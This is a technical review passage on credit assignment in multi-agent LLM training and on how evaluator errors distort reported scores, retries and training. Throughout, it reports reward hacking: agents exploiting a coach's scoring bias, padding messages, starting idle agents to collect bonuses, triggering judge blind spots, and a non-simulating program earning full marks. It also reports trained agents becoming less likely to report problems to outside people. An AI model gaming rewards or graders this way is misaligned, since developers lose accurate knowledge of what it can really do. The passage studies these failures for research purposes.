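Even after training, only 13.0% of worker calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The other 83% made no difference to the result, so they received zero credit. Some of those calls may still have been useful, for example if another worker found the same evidence.

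### Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization: letting the Solver work alone

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, reduced the cost further in March 2026 by studying a team of two. A Thinker writes out its reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, the Solver also attempts the problem alone:

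$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

If a correct answer counts as 1, the Thinker gets 1 when only the joint answer is right, −1 when only the solo answer is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The method then rescales these values for training.

The same comparison would not work for the Solver, because without it there is no final answer, so it would get all the credit for any success. Its reward is instead a weighted average of the joint and solo results, after rescaling. The joint result gets more weight when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

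The researchers compared this method with a shared reward on four models, using the same training algorithm. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to the training problems, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on every model. In the 18 pairings of model and test set, this method scored higher in 13 and lower in 5. Some of the largest differences come from very small tests. For example, a 15-point gain on AMC23 amounts to six problems.

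The advantage was less clear with another training algorithm, where there were four gains, three losses and three ties. Each result comes from one training run, and the counterfactual method used more computation. Li, Tian and colleagues conclude that neither kind of reward is always better.

There may also have been little credit to divide, since removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. Dividing credit more accurately can help more in a team whose members depend heavily on each other.

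The paper also tests a method that takes less compute, in which both agents rate themselves and each other. These ratings adjust each agent's reward only slightly around +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so favorable ratings can't make a wrong answer earn as much as a correct one. The results were again mixed.

### Inferring contributions from one record

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (July 2026), Jiang, Zhu and Zhu tried to avoid reruns entirely. Their method, SLIC, starts from the rubric items that a finished answer satisfied. A language model traces each item back through the record to the agents' statements it relied on. SLIC then determines which groups of agents would have been enough to support the item and calculates Shapley values from those groups.

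Suppose a medical report earns a point for giving the right dose. One researcher found the dose, an editor rephrased the finding, and the writer took the dose from the researcher's original message. The researcher and the writer each get half a point, and the editor gets nothing. If two researchers had found the dose independently, the writer would get two thirds of the point and each researcher one sixth, whereas leave-one-out would give the researchers nothing.

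The main test used 50 medical questions and a team of three, small enough to calculate exact Shapley values for comparison.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.00 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 | 54.8 |
| Judge that estimates contributions directly | 0.48 | 13.7 |
| SLIC | 0.81 | 13.7 |

This test favours the method. The three agents worked on separate parts of each question without influencing each other, and Jiang and colleagues prove that their values should match the classical ones under that condition. They also left out rubric items on which the judge gave contradictory verdicts. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the tracing model missed an alternative route to the same result.

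For more complex teams, the researchers had no exact values, so they inserted errors into each agent's work and measured how far the score fell. With medium or strong errors, the agents' ranking by damage had an average correlation of 0.87 with their ranking by credit. But corrupting the work of an agent that contributed little could sometimes ruin the result, so a developer needs more than the credit ranking to decide which agent to protect against mistakes.

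A single record also can't show what the team would have done without one of its agents. Without the researcher, the writer might have looked up the dose itself. The experiments test whether the credits are plausible, but not whether training on them improves a team.

### MAPPA: a coach for every action

A developer can also have a model score each agent's work directly. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, call this model a coach. In their method, MAPPA, the coach reads an agent's role, input, action and any tool results, then scores the action from 0 to 10.

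One of the teams consists of a data engineer that prepares files, a modeler that trains a prediction model, and an analyst that produces the predictions. If the analyst reports that a file is missing, the coach can identify the earlier agent that should have saved it and give that agent, rather than the analyst, a low score. A team that fails can still learn from the parts it did well.

Despite these individual scores, the agents share some credit. Training adds the scores of later actions to each action's reward, so an early agent also benefits when later work goes well. No score is negative, so additional actions can increase the total, although the data-science team has a limit on turns.

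The largest gains came from a team of three agents that solves competition problems. They draft a solution, check it with code and give the final answer.

| Test | Model | Before training | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% |
| AMC (32 problems) | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% |
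| AMC (32 problems) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% |

The data-science team succeeded in 12 of 24 test runs before training and in 16 at its best. These results are optimistic because the researchers report the best version found during a single training run. The researchers also compare trained teams with untrained ones, so the gains don't show that the coach works better than a shared reward.

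When no correct answer or performance measure is available, the coach judges only whether an action was sensible given the information the agent had. It already scores most actions in the experiments this way, because it receives the true result only for the last agent's last action. Without any true result, the whole reward would depend on the coach's judgment, and nothing in training would correct a persistent mistake.

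In the data-science experiment, the coach scored the agents higher on tasks that involve predicting a number than on tasks that involve predicting a category, by 0.5 to 1.8 points depending on the agent and the stage of training. Later in training, the team kept its gains on the number tasks but lost them on the category tasks. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents exploited this scoring bias. However, the team was already better at the number tasks before training, so it may have earned some of the higher scores. The decline on category tasks was also small, from 9 successful runs to 7.

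Scoring individual turns can fail more severely. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* used a separate model to score each turn to try to prevent idle agents, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking.

### More detailed rewards and more ways to exploit them

Zhang's May 2026 survey of agent teams sorts rewards into eight families. These include a single score for the team's result, scores for individual agents, roles, steps and tool calls, and combinations of several kinds. MAPPA scores steps, while SHARP combines the team's result with individual credit and a tool score.

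More frequent scores give the agents more to learn from, but the agents can also exploit each additional score. An agent rewarded for valid tool calls may make unnecessary ones, and an agent whose messages a judge scores may pad them. The survey found that developers had set the weights in every combined reward by hand, so a poorly chosen weight can make a secondary score outweigh the reward for the team's task.

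In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator, which starts and directs the other agents, initially earned extra reward for running agents in parallel and for making sure they finished. An orchestrator could collect the first bonus by starting agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot therefore reduced the weights of both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task.

The methods in this section compare as follows.

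| Method | Extra work per attempt | Additional judgments that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | None | None |
| Leave-one-out | One run per agent | Scores without each agent |
| Exact Shapley value | One run for every smaller group | Scores of all those groups |
| SHARP | One new answer per worker call | Scores of those answers |
| Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization | One answer by the Solver alone | Score of that answer |
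| SLIC | Tracing the record with a model | Links between statements and results |
| MAPPA | One coach score per action | Every coach score |

### When a shared reward is enough

A shared reward is less unfair over many attempts than it seems in a single attempt. Suppose eight copies of a team try the same task, and four succeed. If the checker writes "looks good" in all eight, training encourages that reply four times and discourages it four times, so the effects cancel. If careful research appears in all four successes but only one failure, training encourages it overall.

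Jha and colleagues rely on this effect. For each problem, they run eight independent teams and give everything that a team's members write the same training signal,

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $R_g$ is the team's reward, $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A successful team loses up to a quarter of its reward for the tokens it uses, which discourages unnecessary messages.

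They trained teams of four small models. In a task where agents had to combine private numbers, teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. In a maze search, communicating agents repeated almost 50% less work and beat independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

There is also a mathematical argument for a shared reward. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that subtracting the team's score without an agent from the shared reward doesn't change the average direction of that agent's training, provided the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did in the current attempt. The shared reward therefore already trains the agent in the right direction on average, though the subtraction can reduce noise.

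That noise grows with the team, because each agent's reward includes the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured the effect. Crediting each agent by the effect of removing it was no better than a shared reward with three agents, but a version of it learned faster in 24 of 30 comparisons with nine agents.

A shared reward can still train a team of nine if there is enough data. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists across 147 environments without estimating anyone's contribution. The trained model scored 23.8% on a test of mathematical proofs when working alone and 39.0% when working as a team. During training, the share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%, although the rewards came from the tasks' results.

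Much of the team's advantage came from using more computation. A single agent with the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the average gain, though it took about three times as long. Neither Zarov and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues compared their shared reward with counterfactual credit, so their results show that a shared reward can be enough, but not that it is best.

A shared reward makes sense when the team is small, attempts can be repeated many times, and a reliable check can score the final result. The case for it is even stronger when only a fallible judge can score the work of partial teams, because counterfactual credit would then depend on the kind of score that misled the developer about the researcher. For a large team whose attempts take hours, the extra runs needed for counterfactual credit may be worthwhile, especially if a program can score them. A developer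 who wants to know which agent to replace needs individual credit in any case.

None of the counterfactual methods can correct a team score that leaves something out. During Avalon-M1's training, agents still refused harmful actions almost every time, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but did not test this. Likewise, if the shop's evaluator gives full marks to a refund that the customer never approved, the Shapley value will divide those marks among the agents that sent it.

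## How evaluator errors affect reported scores, selection and training

An evaluator that gives full marks to an unapproved refund distorts whatever a developer does with its scores, from reporting a success rate to training the next version of the agent. The size of the distortion depends mostly on two numbers. Let $t$ be the share of successful attempts that the evaluator passes, and let $f$ be its false-pass rate. If a share $p$ of all attempts truly succeed, the evaluator passes $tp$ of the attempts correctly and $f(1-p)$ wrongly, so the reported success rate is

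$$r = tp + f(1-p).$$

A developer who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve this for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{t - f}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

### The better evaluator depends on the use

On the 140 web attempts in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, WebVoyager's judge running on GPT-4o had $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.45$, while the Universal Verifier had $t = 0.68$ and $f = 0.01$. The table applies these rates to an agent that truly succeeds half the time.

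| | WebVoyager's judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate (true rate 50%) | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| Error in the reported rate | +10.5 points | −15.5 points |
| Share of passed attempts that are correct | 62.8% | 98.6% |
| Reported lead of an agent that is truly 10 points better | 3.1 points | 6.7 points |

WebVoyager's judge gives a success rate closer to the true one than the Universal Verifier does, although more than a third of the attempts it passes are failures. Its false fails offset about half of its false passes, whereas the Universal Verifier has almost no false passes to offset its false fails. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate is $f/(f + 1 - t)$, where $f$ is the share of failed attempts that the evaluator passes and $t$ is the share of successful attempts that it passes. That rate is 65% for WebVoyager's judge and 3% for the Universal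 Verifier. For an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time, the reported rate would be 48% with WebVoyager's judge and 8% with the Universal Verifier.

A company that acts on whatever the evaluator passes should prefer the Universal Verifier. So should a developer who wants to compare agents, because if the error rates are the same for both agents, the evaluator shrinks the true difference between them by the factor $t - f$, and a small difference is easily lost in noise.

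### Correcting a score with a few human labels

If the developer knew $t$ and $f$ exactly, the correction would recover the true rate of 50% from either evaluator. In practice they come from a small sample that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error that takes this into account. Suppose the evaluator alone scores $n$ attempts, and people label another $m_1$ successes and $m_0$ failures. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

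$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1}\right].$$

Scoring more attempts with the evaluator reduces only the first term in the brackets, and reducing the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by $(t-f)^2$ increases all three terms, and for WebVoyager's judge it more than triples the margin of error.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this division. It takes the evaluator's average over many attempts and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

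$$\hat{p} = r - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{y}_j - y_j),$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the evaluator's verdict on labelled attempt $j$ and $y_j$ is the human label, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose people find 50 successes among 100 labelled attempts, of which the evaluator passes 35. It is 15 points too low on average, so if it passes 34% of another 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 49%. A refined version gives the evaluator less weight when its verdicts say little about the human labels.

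*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. When half of all attempts succeed, its formulas and the one above give the following 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 1,000 scored attempts and 100 labelled ones.

| Method | WebVoyager's judge | Universal Verifier |
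|---|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | ±10 | ±10 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±31 | ±11 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±12 | ±8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±9 | ±7 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is no better than using the human labels alone, and with WebVoyager's judge it is much worse. With the weighted method, adding the Universal Verifier's scores helps about as much as adding 80 human labels, while adding the WebVoyager judge's scores helps about as much as adding 10.

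Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because it still works when the agent's success rate has changed since people labelled the sample. Suppose the agent succeeded half the time when the sample was labelled and now succeeds 80% of the time. The Universal Verifier would report about 55%. Prediction-powered inference would add the old error of 15.5 points to give 70%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 80%.

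That advantage disappears if $t$ and $f$ have changed too. WebVoyager's judge passed 90.6% of a GPT-5 agent's attempts at WebVoyager tasks. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the 140 attempts, which a different agent made on different tasks, gives a success rate of 147%. A developer would notice that this is impossible, but might not notice an incorrect rate between 0 and 100%.

Reusing one set of error rates for several models can also reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's $t - f$ was 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating $t - f$ separately for each model and publishing both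 values and the difference between them, with margins of error. Separate estimates require some of the labelling that sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) already reports results this way. It used 164 labelled pairs of review items to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and resampled both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times to obtain margins of error. If the judge called a smaller share of pairs similar than its false-pass rate of 3.2%, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero.

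### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

A developer can also let an agent retry until the evaluator passes an attempt. Each attempt is passed and correct with probability $tp$, and passed and wrong with probability $f(1-p)$. The attempt that ends the search is therefore correct with probability

$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)},$$

however many attempts came before it. More attempts make it likelier that the evaluator accepts something, but they don't make the accepted attempt more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of a correct result within $N$ attempts as this limit multiplied by $1-(1-r)^N$, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one. For the agent that succeeds half the time:

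| Attempts allowed | WebVoyager's judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% |
| 5 | 62% | 87% |
| 10 | 63% | 97% |
| No limit | 63% | 99% |

With only one attempt, either evaluator lowers the success rate below the 50% the agent achieves alone, because a rejected success leaves the user with nothing. Iyengar found the same with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt through a judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no judge for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Filtering a single attempt may still be worthwhile if a person takes over rejected cases.

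The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, only 41% of the attempts that the Universal Verifier accepts are correct, even with a false-pass rate of 1%. Retries also concentrate on these tasks because the agent finishes the easy ones quickly. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below 10, even if attempts are free. If the penalty for a wrong program exceeds the benefit of a right one, the best number can be zero.

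Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On a set of maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed the results, raising the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%. On difficult science questions, the same procedure added 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

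The false-pass rate can also rise as agents improve. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs in total. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar change in robotics. Tuning a controller on verified successes raised its success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%, while a judge's false-pass rate on one type of failure rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. A developer therefore has to measure $f$ again whenever the agent changes.

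### Training on random and systematic errors

In training, the effect of an evaluator's errors depends on whether the agent can influence them. If the errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded, a failed attempt receives an average reward of $f$ and a successful one receives $t$. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task with their average, which removes the constant $f$ and leaves the true reward multiplied by $t - f$. Training then still favours the right behaviour but needs more data.

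*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of evaluator errors in training and found broad support for this. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the maths questions, so that $t - f$ was only 0.2. A Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

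The kind of error matters too, even when $t - f$ is the same. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), false passes are often more damaging than false fails, and more training can't help if $t - f$ is zero or negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), one of the more optimistic studies, drew new random errors each time the agent was given a task, so it did not test persistent blind spots.

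*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such blind spots by writing a judge's score as

$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Random evaluator errors average out over many attempts, but biased errors depend on features of the answer, so an agent can raise its score by producing more of those features. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the evaluator wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the evaluator accepted such answers only half the time, the agent did not learn to exploit the error. Training can also reinforce a feature only if the agent already produces it occasionally. Cursor's Composer met both conditions, because it sometimes made broken tool calls and its reward did not penalize them.

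Some false passes are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring gaps in a programming benchmark's tests. These gaps inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on better tests, and the false passes did not increase over 800 training steps. An evaluator's false-pass rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm training.

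### Proxy and true reward during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this harm as it developed. They trained a Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge awarding points on a rubric for each question. Three stronger models that were not used in training applied the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected.

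| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. That model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training.

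The panel can be wrong, but requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the estimate of wrong credit conservative. The results also show that a better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that when GPT-OSS-120B was used in training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4% of the questions. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

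*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) trained desktop agents on the verdicts of a small judge that saw only the final screenshot. On Linux tasks, the judge passed about 48% of successes and 25% of failures. Training on its verdicts still raised the success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 41.8%, so a weak evaluator can be useful if its errors are hard to exploit.

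They also replaced each verdict with $(\text{verdict} - f)/(t - f)$, the Rogan–Gladen formula for a single attempt. With a separate agent for each operating system, this raised success rates by an average of 5.1 points more than the uncorrected verdicts did. Removing bias probably doesn't explain the gain. Within one operating system, the correction shifts and stretches every reward equally, so it doesn't change which attempts score higher. When one agent served all three systems, the correction changed the balance between them, but the gain was only 1.6 points. The difference could be due to the different scale of the rewards, or to chance, since the published success rates have no margins of error.

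### Remedies during training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections for known error rates, one of which needs only the false-fail rate. The table lists their results alongside other remedies from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule | Failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own typical mistakes |
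| Asking a small model to recheck the rule's rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step | The small model's false-pass rate is unknown |
| Retraining a judge on its known false passes | Average number of false passes in training fell from 655 to 42 | A new search found others that still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Using a trusted evaluator at every second step | Prevented collapse | The agent kept producing the exploitable feature |
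| Repairing the programs that grade agents | Exploited attempts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Each environment needs its own repairs |

Evidence supports using most of these remedies against only one kind of error. For example, correcting for average error rates has not been tried against false passes that the agent can learn to trigger.

Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a new random selection of criteria at every training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that adds rules whenever it detects an exploit, and another that combines the rubric with a test of whether the code works.

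A developer also needs to know when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* scores the agent's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain the stronger judge's scores falling while the training judge's rise. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and needs no second judge. They measure how much the probability of the model's rubric-guided answers drops when the rubric is removed from its input. This drop stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs, while the training reward peaked only at or near the end.

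### Defects in programs that check results

Grading programs are less susceptible to persuasion than judges, but they also make errors. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built 23 tasks in which coding agents restore old software or write an engineering program from a specification. Hidden programs grade the results. While building and auditing these graders, they found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the agent.

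These are counts of defects, not error rates, and the imbalance may partly reflect how people find them. People investigate when a strong agent fails a task, but a false pass looks like an ordinary success. The direction of error also varies with the evaluator. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-using agents mainly err by accepting incomplete tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers who screened the original SWE-bench flagged 61.1% of its tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. A year after the screened version was released, 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

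One of the three checks Liu and colleagues recommend is to solve each task exactly as the specification prescribes and see whether the result meets the pass mark. Its first use revealed four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet.

Another is to investigate when several agents independently give the same answer and it contradicts the reference. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which turned out to use a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement doesn't prove the reference wrong, though, because in another case four agents agreed with each other and the reference was right.

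The last check is to recompute any figure that a submission reports about itself. The grader for a fluid-simulation task relied on such a figure and gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The three strongest agents had written real simulations, but their full marks were not evidence of this because a program that simulated nothing could get the same score. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim based on those scores.
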